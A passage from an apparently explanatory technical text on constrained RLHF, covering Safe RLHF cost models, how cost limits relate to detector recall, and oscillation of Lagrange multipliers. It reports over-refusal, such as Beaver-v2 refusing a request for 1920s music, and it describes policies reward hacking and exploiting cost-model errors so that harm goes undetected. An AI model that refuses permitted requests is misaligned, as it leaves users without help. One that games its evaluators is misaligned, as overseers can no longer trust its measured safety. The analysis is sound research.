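| People | 364 | 89% | 238 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 245 | 80% | 268 | 82% |

Helpfulness and safety improved together, which is possible when the starting model is far from the best trade-off between them. By the third round, the policy was already safe enough according to its own cost model, so most of the remaining improvement was in helpfulness.

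### Which parts of the method mattered

Dai and colleagues ran three comparisons to isolate the source of the gains. In the first, they had annotators give a single overall preference on the first round's responses, then ran standard RLHF on those labels. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels.

The second comparison kept the constraint but replaced the cost model with the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier. Harmlessness again improved much less. A classifier is trained to separate safe responses from harmful ones, which does little to teach it which of two harmful responses is worse. Early in the policy's training, when many responses are harmful, that ranking indicates how the policy should change. Dai and colleagues likewise attribute the direction of improvement to the rankings and the threshold to the labels.

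The third comparison replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed weight ν, so that the reward became R − νC.

| Fixed weight ν | Result reported by Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.5 | Helpfulness improved at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1, 2 | Improvements in both smaller than with Safe RLHF |
| 5, 10, 100 | Harmlessness improved at the expense of helpfulness |

This is weaker evidence for the adjustable multiplier than it seems. With a KL penalty, fixing λ at its optimal value should in theory give the same policy, so the advantage must come from how the fixed weights were searched or from what happens during training. Dai and colleagues tested no weights between 2 and 5. Their formula for the fixed-weight reward also lacks the division by 1 + λ, so a weight of 100 would have made the KL penalty very weak relative to the reward. During training, an adjustable multiplier can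 penalize harm heavily at first and less once the average cost is under the limit, which no fixed weight can do. The experiment shows that an adjustable multiplier beat a coarse search over seven weights, which is useful to know because testing each weight takes a full training run.

### How far the results carry over

Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers to more than half of the evaluation prompts, so it was easy to improve a lot. A starting model that already had safety training would have less room to improve, and its remaining failures would probably be harder to detect.

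Dai and colleagues also wrote much of the test themselves. It combined prompts designed around their 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that they had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of red teaming. Beaver-v3 was therefore tested partly on attacks by the same researchers whose other attacks it had trained on. GPT-4 served as an independent judge, but its instructions listed the same 14 categories, so it applied the project's own definition of harm.

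Another problem is that the unified reward and cost models learned from the same labels as the models used in training. Dai and colleagues used the unified models to plot each policy's progress and, along with a small human evaluation, to choose which checkpoint of each run to keep. They selected checkpoints this way because they had found that continued training against the same two training models easily led to reward hacking. They did this for every method, so the comparisons between methods are fair in that respect. The headline figure of 2.45% comes from human judgments, but the unified scores affect it indirectly because they helped determine which checkpoint was judged.

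Other groups have since tested Safe RLHF with their own prompts and judges. Peng and colleagues evaluated the released model made from Alpaca-7B. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) had people judge a Safe RLHF model's responses to the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public set of requests for harmful content. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* repeated the whole procedure on a newer model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a limit of −10.

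| Test | Judge | Safe before | Safe after Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues' own prompts | Annotators | 47% | 98% |
| Test set from the same project (Peng and colleagues) | Cost model | 44% | 91% |
| Mostly other datasets (Peng and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 24% | 51% |
| JailbreakBench (Pandit and colleagues) | People | Not reported | 57% |
| *BeaverTails* test set, Qwen2.5-3B (*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*) | Cost model | 55% | 93% |

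The method made the model safer in every comparison that includes a figure for the starting model. The improvement also carried over to other prompts and another judge. The Qwen model improved on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in its training, and GPT-4o-mini rated its responses less harmful than the starting model's on 68% of prompts and more harmful on 12%.

The level of safety doesn't carry over nearly as well. It is above 90% on prompts from the project's own datasets and between 50% and 60% on the outside tests. Those tests probably contain harder prompts, so the drop probably isn't due to the cost model's errors alone. Still, someone who knew only that the policy had met its cost limit would have badly overestimated its safety on unfamiliar requests.

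### The cost model in later work

Dai and colleagues released their models and data, and the cost models became standard in later research. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* uses one of them to adjust the multiplier and another to score the trained policies. Its method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. This uses less memory than Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) still scores responses with the unified reward and cost models, but adds GPT-5.1 as a second judge.

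Related cost models in training and evaluation are likely to share flaws, so a policy that has learned to exploit one may also receive a safe score from the other. The DPO experiments also suggest that Beaver-v3 has an advantage on its own project's test set. With the project's own models as judges, it scored higher than the new methods on the Safe RLHF test set but lower on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

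Some successors to Safe RLHF keep the cost model but change the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for not guaranteeing that the trained policy meets its limit, and replaces the limit on average cost with a condition that must hold with high probability. This guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, so it covers sampling error but not labelling errors or harms the cost model misses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps both the quality and cost scores but applies the trade-off during text generation, without changing the policy's weights. SafeDPO drops the cost model. It reverses a preference pair when the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, then trains on the pairs directly.

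### Does the cost model react to words or to meaning?

Pandit and colleagues criticize the cost model most directly. They argue that it responds more to alarming words than to what a response means. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says this is impossible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model gave this response 0.80, where scores above zero mean unsafe. It gave 0.70 to a response that refused to help someone steal government data and called such methods dangerous and unethical. Humans had labeled both responses safe.

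If the harm model often penalizes harmless answers for containing certain words, constrained training will steer the policy away from those words, including ones that a good refusal or safety warning needs. The opposite error is worse, because a harmful answer in mild language could pass.

Pandit and colleagues measured the problem on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. They took a Safe RLHF model's responses and counted how many each judge accepted as correct behaviour:

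| Judge | Harmless prompts (of 250) | Harmful prompts (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 221 | 179 |
| Safe RLHF cost model | 18 | 14 |

On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, the cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones.

These rates are hard to reconcile with other measurements. They imply an accuracy of 58% on the 1,000 examples, whereas Dai and colleagues reported about 86% for their unified model. Pandit and colleagues also found that the cost model passed only 9.4% of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF policy, whereas Peng and colleagues found that a cost model from the same project passed 91% of such responses. The prompts differed, but hardly enough to explain a tenfold gap. A cost model could flag nearly everything because of a different input format, a misplaced cut-off, or sensitivity to wording, since refusals tend to repeat the alarming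 words in the request. The examples are a good reason to check a cost model for this fault, but the rates are poor evidence of how common it is. A cleaner test would reword responses without changing their meaning and measure how much the cost changes.

Pandit and colleagues also argue that the ranking term can push a safe response's cost above zero. If annotators label two responses safe but rank the second as slightly more harmful, the ranking term raises the second response's cost while the safety label lowers it. A prompt with K responses has K(K − 1)/2 pairs but only K labels, so they calculate that the ranking term outweighs the labels once there are about five responses.

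However, the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both labels again in every pair, so the two forces grow together. If the safer response has cost C₁, the best cost C₂ for the other one satisfies

$$\sigma(C_2) = \sigma(C_1 - C_2), \qquad \text{so} \qquad C_2 = \frac{C_1}{2}$$

Substituting C₁ = −0.9 from Pandit and colleagues' example gives C₂ = −0.45, which is still safe however many pairs there are. The remaining objection is that the ranking term moves safe responses closer to zero, leaving less margin for error. That could matter in practice, because both responses were safe in 83% of the pairs in the third round.

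Their alternative is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe rather than ranked. When they swapped it into Safe RLHF without changing the rest of the method, the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench rose from 57% to 71% in human ratings, and from 53% to 68% in ratings from WildGuard, an outside safety classifier.

This seems to contradict Dai and colleagues' finding that a plain classifier was inferior, but the two classifiers were very different. The newer one started from a safety-trained chat model, and its data concentrated on jailbreaks, including 200 prompts written in the style of JailbreakBench. Its cost also runs from 0 to 1, which leaves less room for safety compensation. Any of these differences could outweigh the loss of the rankings.

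The two groups also meant different things by harm. Pandit and colleagues labelled a response unsafe if its content could help someone do harm, whatever the user seemed to want. Under that rule, advice on how characters in a dystopian novel might smuggle messages past surveillance was unsafe. Other annotators might reasonably call it harmless fiction, and a cost model trained on their labels would not penalize the policy for writing it. Designers of a detector for coding agents must similarly decide whether a failed attempt to tamper with the tests counts as a violation.

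## Setting the limits on cost and on reward

After deciding what counts as harm, a designer still has to choose the cost limit d. If each flagged response has a cost of 1 and all others 0, d limits the share of responses that the detector flags, which can be very different from the share that are harmful.

### How much harm a limit allows

Let h be the true harm rate, the share of the policy's responses that are harmful. The earlier formula for average cost then gives the flag rate:

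$$\text{flag rate} = \text{recall} \times h + \text{false positive rate} \times (1-h)$$

Setting the flag rate equal to d and solving for h gives the most harm that the limit allows:

$$h_{\max} = \frac{d - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

With a false positive rate of 5% and a recall of 70%, a limit of 10% allows a harm rate of 7.7%. If recall falls to 30%, the same limit allows 20%. The table gives the harm rate allowed by two limits, with the false positive rate held at 5%.

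| Recall | Limit of 6% | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| 70% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| 30% | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| 20% | 6.7% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 20.0% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the policy would meet the 10% limit even if every response were harmful. A tighter limit reduces the allowed harm at every level of recall, but if recall falls from 70% to 30%, the allowed harm is multiplied by 2.6 in both columns.

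Recall can be very low in practice. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model judging AI agents that handle transactions over several turns caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns. In one case it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that when recall is that low, a flag rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate.

### Limits below the false positive rate

A harmless policy still has a flag rate of 5% if the detector flags 5% of its good responses. To meet a limit under 5%, the policy has to stop giving some of the good responses that set off false alarms.

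Suppose 10% of prompts are harmless but sound dangerous, such as a novelist's question about poisons. The detector flags 41% of full answers to these prompts and 1% of all other responses, including refusals. If a policy answers all of these prompts in full, the detector flags 5% of its responses overall. If the limit is 2%, even a policy that does no harm has to refuse three quarters of these prompts. This is *over-refusal*, where a model declines requests that it should answer.

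A limit above 5% can have the same effect. If the policy refuses all the alarming but harmless prompts, its false positive rate drops to 1%. With 70% recall, a 10% limit then allows a harm rate of 13.0%, up from 7.7%. So the policy can give up useful answers and produce more harmful ones within the same limit. This raises quality whenever the harmful answers add more quality per alarm than the useful ones, because false and true alarms have the same cost.

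There is little direct evidence of how often constrained reinforcement learning causes over-refusal. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3, the second and third policies from Safe RLHF, often refused ordinary questions. In one example, Beaver-v2 refused a request for some cool music from the 1920s, citing copyright restrictions, while Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v3 answered. The paper gives sample answers but no refusal rate, and it promotes a competing method. Still, the reported refusals are consistent with Safe RLHF's cost limits, which were d = 0 for Beaver-v1 and a stricter d = −3 for the other two. The training data also changed between rounds, so the stricter limit may not be the cause.

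Measured rates of over-refusal come from safety training without a cost limit. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes over-refusal as a known side effect of stronger safety training. Researchers measure it with harmless prompts that sound risky. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmless prompts on one benchmark from 10% to 67% when the harmless training examples were generic instructions. The paper traces over-refusal to phrases that the model had learned to associate with harm. Words like "inject" and "drop" are routine in database work but alarming in a safety context. Adding harmless training examples that contained such phrases reduced over-refusal.

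A cost limit on measured harm also cannot distinguish between models that have the same low harm rate but differ in how often they refuse harmless prompts. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compared two training methods that did equally well on the harmful prompts of HarmBench. On 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because aligned models tend to refuse them, the starting model refused 53%, the model trained with one method refused 66%, and the model trained with the other refused almost all.

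One remedy is to put a separate limit on refusals of harmless prompts. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) does something similar in supervised fine-tuning by constraining how likely the model is to refuse individual training prompts, both safe and unsafe. A single fixed penalty discouraged refusals too much on safe prompts and encouraged them too little on unsafe ones. With limits on individual examples, 96.6% of responses were harmless, and the model won 45.0% of comparisons with its starting model on ordinary instructions. SafeDPO, at one of its settings, reached 78.6% and 15.7% on the same measures. Safety therefore need not ruin ordinary usefulness, though reinforcement learning may be harder to control because the policy writes its own responses.

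### From a harm target to a limit

A designer can start from the harm rate that seems tolerable and work back to the limit:

$$d = \text{false positive rate} + (\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}) \times h_{\text{target}}$$

For a target harm rate of 2%, with 70% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the limit d is 6.3%. Most of that limit is an allowance for false alarms, so the harm rate it allows is sensitive to the false positive rate. The same limit allows a harm rate of 3.5% if the true false positive rate is 4%, but only 0.5% if it is 6%.

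Both detector rates have to come from a *calibration set*, a sample of responses that people have labelled. With 1,000 good responses, a 5% false positive rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which adds about 1 point of uncertainty to the harm rate. An estimate of 70% recall from 100 harmful responses has a larger standard error, 4.6 points, but adds only about 0.1 points of uncertainty when the harm rate is 2%. When harm is rare, labelling more good responses therefore reduces uncertainty in the limit more than labelling more harmful ones.

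*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the underlying correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges because their raw scores are biased. The correction gets less precise as the detector gets worse, since its variance is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between recall and the false positive rate, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). In the example, a fall in recall from 70% to 30% makes the standard error 2.6 times as large.

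The same paper warns against using one calibration for two models, because if the judge's error rates differ between them, the corrected scores can rank them in the wrong order. Constrained training creates this situation, since the trained policy differs from the starting model and training favours harms that the detector misses. A limit based on the detector's recall on the starting model's responses will usually be too loose by the end of training, so the designer needs fresh labels on the policy's later responses.

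### Raw cost scores have no natural unit

Many training runs limit the average raw score of a cost model instead of using the flags, which makes the choice of limit look arbitrary. Safe RLHF used limits of 0 and −3, and a later experiment with Qwen2.5-3B used −10. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* tried several limits, found that looser ones made the model more helpful but less harmless, and chose 1.495 as a good compromise. That limit is on the unsafe side of the Safe RLHF scale, where zero separates safe from unsafe.

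In principle the Safe RLHF scale does have a meaning, since σ(C) estimates the chance that an annotator would label a response harmful. A score of −10 would then mean a chance of about 1 in 22,000. No annotation project could check such a figure, and results from trained policies suggest that very low scores don't deserve this reading. Peng and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with SACPO, the method from *Stepwise Alignment*, on models that both started from Alpaca-7B:

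| Method | Average cost | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |

Safe RLHF had the lower cost, but GPT-4 rated SACPO safer. The cost model and GPT-4 mostly scored different prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement. With Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF had the lower cost and GPT-4 also rated it safer. A limit on raw cost would have ranked the Alpaca models by how far their costs fell below zero, although that distance did not predict GPT-4's safety ratings well.

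To express the limit as a probability of harm, a designer can sample responses from the policy at every level of cost, have people label them, and fit a curve that converts each cost score to a probability of harm. The limit then applies to the average probability. If the curve is σ(C) itself, the earlier policy with half its responses at −9 and half at 3 has an estimated harm rate of 48%, even though it meets a limit of −3 on average cost. Converting each score before averaging removes most of the safety compensation.

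The conversion is a drawback during training because the curve is nearly flat at high scores and barely distinguishes a bad response from a worse one. Safe RLHF's comparison with a plain classifier suggested that such distinctions help. One solution is to keep raw scores in the policy update and use the estimated harm rate to decide when to raise or lower the penalty.

A designer may also want to know how much a limit will reduce quality before starting a training run. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* takes several responses to each of a small set of calibration prompts and reweights them to estimate the average cost at any multiplier λ. That cost never rises as λ rises, so a binary search can find the multiplier for a given limit d. The designer could use the same samples to make a rough table of quality against d. However, the estimate is sensitive to differences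 between the calibration prompts and users' prompts, and it can't cover kinds of response that the starting model never produced.

### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

RAD, the stochastic-dominance method in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compares the policy's costs with a reference model's point by point. Sort each model's costs from lowest to highest, and let Q(u) be the cost a fraction u of the way up, so that Q(0.5) is the median. RAD then requires

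$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(u) - Q_{\pi}(u)\big)_+\,du \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The bracket is the improvement over the reference model at that point, and the plus sign means that any deterioration counts as zero. The weights w(u) let the designer emphasise the worst responses, and κ is the required improvement.

This condition is looser than true stochastic dominance. Suppose the reference model has four equally common costs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the new policy has −50, −1, 1 and 12. The only improvement is 48 points in the best quarter of responses. With equal weights the integral is 12, so the policy passes at κ = 10 even though its worst quarter is 10 points worse. Its average cost is −9.5, so it would fail an average limit of −10. Putting all the weight on the worst quarter would also reject it. In general, the equal-weight version of RAD is never stricter than the matching average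 limit, because it ignores every deterioration. The paper states that its guarantee holds only if deteriorations vanish, and reports that they typically shrink towards zero as training converges.

The experiments also support weighting the tail. They used Qwen2.5-3B, with κ = 10 for RAD and d = −10 for Safe RLHF, since the reference model's average cost was about zero. The safe shares in the table come from the cost model used in training. The last column gives GPT-4o-mini's comparisons with Safe RLHF on HarmBench.

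| Constraint | Safe responses | Less harmful / tie / more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, average cost | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| RAD, a single quantile | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| RAD, worst tail only | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |

The equal-weight and single-quantile versions scored below Safe RLHF on safe responses, and their results varied a lot across the three random seeds. The tail version was the safest as measured by the cost model, although its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's. Its responses scored lower for helpfulness. The exponential version gained three points in safety with about the same helpfulness. That gain is modest and depends on the cost model ranking the worst responses correctly.

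*Rectified Policy Optimization* (RePO), by Peng and colleagues, goes further and aims for a cost of zero or less on every response. Within each training batch, it trains the responses that meet this limit for quality alone and the rest on a mixture of quality and cost. The penalty weight rises with the average positive cost, up to a fixed maximum, and never falls. In the earlier comparison, RePO produced more safe responses than Safe RLHF with both starting models.

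Pandit and colleagues object that enforcing a limit on every sample makes optimisation brittle, because the single worst violation dominates. RePO avoids the extreme form of this by penalising the average of the positive costs. False positives are a more serious problem. A limit on every response forbids every good answer that the detector flags by mistake, and if the penalty weight can't fall, each false alarm pushes it higher. RePO improved the reward model's helpfulness score, which suggests that the model wasn't simply refusing everything. A direct test would measure how often it refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

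### Ceilings on the quality proxy

The quality proxy may need a limit as well, because overoptimisation makes very high scores misleading. Moskovitz and colleagues call the score at which overoptimisation begins the *proxy point*. They train the policy to reach this score and then stop trying to raise it.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. They used two proxies for quality. METEOR measures overlap with the line a person wrote, including synonyms, and the intent score checks whether the two lines have the same purpose, such as asking a question. Human ratings were too expensive, so the "true" score combined three other measures of overlap with three measures of variety. They chose this combination because it rose and then fell as either proxy increased. The experiment can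 therefore test a remedy for overoptimisation, but it doesn't show how common the problem is with human judges.

They first trained policies on one proxy at a time, without a KL penalty, and recorded where the true score peaked. They then fitted a surface to the true score as a function of both proxies, because the two are correlated, and took its highest point. That point differed from the pair of separate peaks, and thresholds based on it produced better policies. Evidently, a safe score for one proxy can depend on the score of the other.

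With thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, they compared several objectives:

| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a weighted sum of the proxies, with a KL penalty |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise the weighted squared distance from the two thresholds |
| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted sum, with each proxy at or below its threshold |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model, with each proxy at or above its threshold |
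| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model, with each proxy equal to its threshold |

ξ-PPO had the best true score at the end of training, slightly ahead of μ-PPO, which had drifted past the intent threshold. Under an equality constraint the multiplier can turn negative, so training pushes a proxy back down once it gets too high. All-PPO kept both proxies below their thresholds but did worse, probably because its training was less stable. To make the comparison fair, Moskovitz and colleagues gave PPO and PPO-SAT ten runs to find good weights, the same number that they had used to find the proxy points. When they trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, ξ-PPO held its true score better.

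The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. When both were 10% too low, the true score rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value, though the policy stayed in the range where the proxies still worked. When both were 10% too high, training gave too little weight to staying close to the starting model and overoptimised the proxies, which also reduced quality.

A quality ceiling can also reduce harm. In the earlier example with responses of quality 4 and 10, the cost limit let the policy choose the higher-cost response B 20% of the time. Capping average quality at 4.6 as well lowers that limit to 10%. This helps when the harmful responses have the highest quality scores. But because the ceiling applies to the average, a policy can still overoptimise some responses and offset them with poor ones.

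The idea of a proxy point also applies to the cost model. Below some score, people no longer see any difference in harm, so a lower limit only rewards responses that exploit the cost model's errors. Human labels for responses at several cost levels would show roughly where that happens, and would be a better basis for choosing a limit of −3 or −10 than the size of the number.

### Searching for thresholds in a single run

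Finding the proxy points took ten runs of 128,000 steps each. To save computation, Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for thresholds during one run of 256,000 steps, using the Nelder–Mead method. With two thresholds, this method keeps three candidate pairs, which form a triangle. It drops the pair with the lowest true score and tries its mirror image on the other side of the triangle.

For example, suppose the candidate thresholds for intent and METEOR are (0.44, 0.18), (0.46, 0.20) and (0.42, 0.20), and the last is the worst. The midpoint of the other two is (0.45, 0.19), and reflecting the worst candidate through it gives a new candidate, (0.48, 0.18). ξ-PPO then trains the policy towards these thresholds, and the true score at the end of training determines the next move. The triangle formed by the three candidates stretches when a move succeeds and shrinks when moves stop helping.

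The search performed well with far less computation, but the first candidates had to be close to the starting model's scores, or the search would propose pairs that no policy could reach. The researchers limited each pair to an eighth of the run. One run stopped at a local peak, while others found the highest one. The researchers caution that the range of reachable thresholds was small, so the first triangle may already have contained a good pair.

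Every version of the method needs some access to the true score. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest pausing training now and then to ask human evaluators. In the single-run search, each new candidate would require another round of ratings, and noise in those ratings could move the triangle in the wrong direction. Their experiment used an automatic score, which avoided most of these problems.

### Tests with larger reward models

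Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the constrained method on a larger scale in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. A gold model based on Llama3-8B was used in place of human judges to label 30,000 preference pairs for three proxy reward models, with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy started from Alpaca-7B.

The constraint held the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing. Many policies have the same proxy score, and training can move from one to another without crossing the limit. Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimisation begins. They also saw the instability common when training adjusts a multiplier.

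Their explanation concerns responses unlike the reward model's training data. They called a response unsupported if it contained any token very unlikely to appear at that point in the training data. When they compared new responses with those of the starting model, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses but only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew during ordinary training, so a given proxy score is weaker evidence of quality late in a run than when the designer measured the proxy point.

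The paper's own method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value, which steers the policy back to responses that the reward model can evaluate. It achieved the highest gold score with all three proxies and kept improving at distances from the starting model where a KL penalty had failed. The gold model is more consistent than people are, so human raters might not show the same advantage. For a designer who does use a threshold, the result is a reason to keep checking true quality after the proxy reaches its target.

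## Adjusting the penalty during training, and why it oscillates

A cost limit sets how much measured harm the trained policy may cause, but each policy update during training also needs a value for the multiplier λ. The right value depends on how much quality the policy could gain by exceeding the limit, which nobody knows in advance. Primal-dual training learns the value by raising λ while the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. The cost and λ tend to oscillate around their targets, and a run can end at any point in the oscillation.

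### The primal-dual algorithm

Each update has four steps:

1. Sample a batch of prompts and let the current policy write responses.
2. Score every response with the quality proxy and the safety detector, and average the costs to get an estimate Ĉ.
3. Update the policy with PPO or a similar method, using R − λC as the reward and keeping the KL penalty.
4. Update the multiplier with step size η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)\big)$$

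In the earlier two-response example, A has quality 4 and cost 0, B has quality 10 and cost 1, and d = 0.2. If λ = 5, η = 0.5 and the policy chooses B in 60% of the batch, the average cost is 0.6. This is 0.4 above the limit, so λ rises to 5.2. B's penalised score is now 4.8, which still beats A's 4, so the next policy update makes B more common.

If we ignore the KL penalty, B starts to decline only when λ passes 6. The cost is still above the limit then, so λ keeps rising. λ peaks when B is back at 20%, and this high λ pushes B well below the limit. λ starts to fall only once B is below the limit, and B rises again only after λ drops below 6.

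In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found this pattern in simulated robots, with λ lagging a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Control engineers call such a rule *integral control* because λ is a running total of past violations.

### When the multiplier overshoots

The two-response example is simple enough to work out when this happens. Let x be the log-odds of B against A, so that the policy chooses B with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A small change in x changes p by v = p(1 − p) times as much. If x follows the gradient of the Lagrangian at rate α, and the starting model plays A and B equally often, then

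$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha v\,(6 - \lambda - \beta x), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \eta\,(p - 0.2)$$

Both rates are zero at the optimum, where p = 0.2 and v = 0.16. Write X and Λ for the distances of x and λ from their optimal values. Close to the optimum,

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = -\alpha v\,(\beta X + \Lambda), \qquad \frac{d\Lambda}{dt} = \eta v X$$

and combining the two gives

$$\frac{d^2X}{dt^2} + \alpha\beta v\,\frac{dX}{dt} + \alpha\eta v^2 X = 0$$

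This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. All of the friction, the middle term, comes from the KL penalty. The weight swings past its resting point when (αβv)² is less than 4αηv², which simplifies to

$$\eta > \frac{\alpha\beta^2}{4}$$

With β = 0 there is no friction, and the swings never die down.

Real training moves in separate steps, which makes matters worse. In the algorithm above, one batch serves both updates, so λ responds to the policy as it was before its latest change. If the cost reading is τ updates old and the swings are slow, the delay reduces the friction as if β had become

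$$\beta - \eta v \tau$$

The algorithm above has τ = 1. When this quantity is negative, each swing is larger than the last. The table gives both thresholds for α = 1.

| β | λ overshoots if η is above | Swings grow if η is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.625 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000000025 | 0.000625 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a full cycle takes about 125 updates, and each cycle is a little under half the size of the one before. With the same η and no KL penalty, each cycle is about 17% larger than the last. A tiny η avoids overshoot but makes λ adjust very slowly. At β = 0.1 and η = 0.0001, λ takes about 6,000 updates to close 63% of a gap, and the policy may exceed the limit for most of that time.

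The order of the updates also affects the oscillation. Stooke and colleagues update λ first and use the new value in the policy update, which removes the one-step delay without extra computation. In the example, the swings then stay the same size when β = 0 and shrink for any positive β.

These results hold only near the optimum. Further away, v shrinks towards zero as the policy approaches always or never choosing B, so gradient updates hardly change the policy. It can stay at one extreme for a long time while λ grows far larger than necessary.

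### Why the average can be right and the last policy wrong

Most convergence guarantees for primal-dual training cover the average of all the policies in a run. Because λ is a running total, part of the reason takes one line. Adding up K updates gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\,(C_k - d) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}}}{\eta K}$$

If λ grows from 0 to 6 over 1,000 updates at η = 0.1, the average cost exceeds the limit by at most 0.06. A run ten times as long that ends at the same λ exceeds it by at most 0.006. However, the bound doesn't limit the cost of any single policy. For example, the policy could always choose B after every fifth update and never choose it after the others. The run's average cost would be exactly 0.2, but the *last iterate*, the policy the developer deploys, would have a cost of either 1 or 0.

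Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, saw something similar in a simulated walking robot with a limit on its height. During training, the robot alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met the limit but ignored the task. The learning curves looked stable when averaged over several runs because the runs oscillated at different times. Evaluations of such methods should therefore look at individual runs.

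Averaging the networks' weights doesn't help either. In a test with only two states, the average of the policies' behaviour converged, but a network with averaged weights did not. A developer could keep every policy from the run and pick one at random for each prompt, which would meet the limit on average but require storing them all. The guarantee in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* likewise covers a policy drawn at random from all the iterations.

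Choosing a good checkpoint from the run can also work, but the lowest measured cost among many checkpoints is partly due to luck, so the chosen checkpoint needs to be scored again on a fresh sample of responses before anyone relies on its score.

### Noise, delay and scale in real runs

Language-model runs have several problems that the two-response example leaves out. One is that the cost estimate is noisy. If the policy chooses B 20% of the time, the estimate from a batch of 128 responses has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If the limit and the true rate are both 2%, the standard error is 1.2 points, more than half the limit. With a large η, this noise causes large changes in λ.

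Smoothing the cost estimate, as Safe RLHF does with a moving average, reduces the noise but adds delay. If the average lags by ten updates, the η at which swings start to grow in the example falls roughly tenfold, from 0.625 to about 0.06 at β = 0.1.

Momentum in the optimiser for λ has a similar effect, because it mixes old violations into each step. The average lag is nine updates with a momentum of 0.9 and about a ninth of an update with 0.1. In their dialogue experiments with proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues got better results with a momentum of 0.1 or none. With more momentum, the multipliers stayed high too long after the policy met the constraint, and low too long after the policy broke the constraint.

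Another problem was that the value network, which predicts future reward and cost, was so inaccurate early in training that λ could move in the wrong direction. They replaced its predictions with the scores actually collected over the rest of each episode.

The scale of the reward also matters, because scaling the reward up or down moves λ* in the same direction. With η = 0.1 and a steady violation of 0.1, λ takes 600 updates to climb from 0 to 6 but 6,000 to reach 60. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, which gives reward and cost equal weight at λ = 1. They tested the correction on a simple navigation task with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. Learning had differed dramatically across the three scales, but the correction made it nearly identical.

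### PID control

The main proposal of Stooke and colleagues is to borrow a standard controller from engineering, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It computes λ from three terms:

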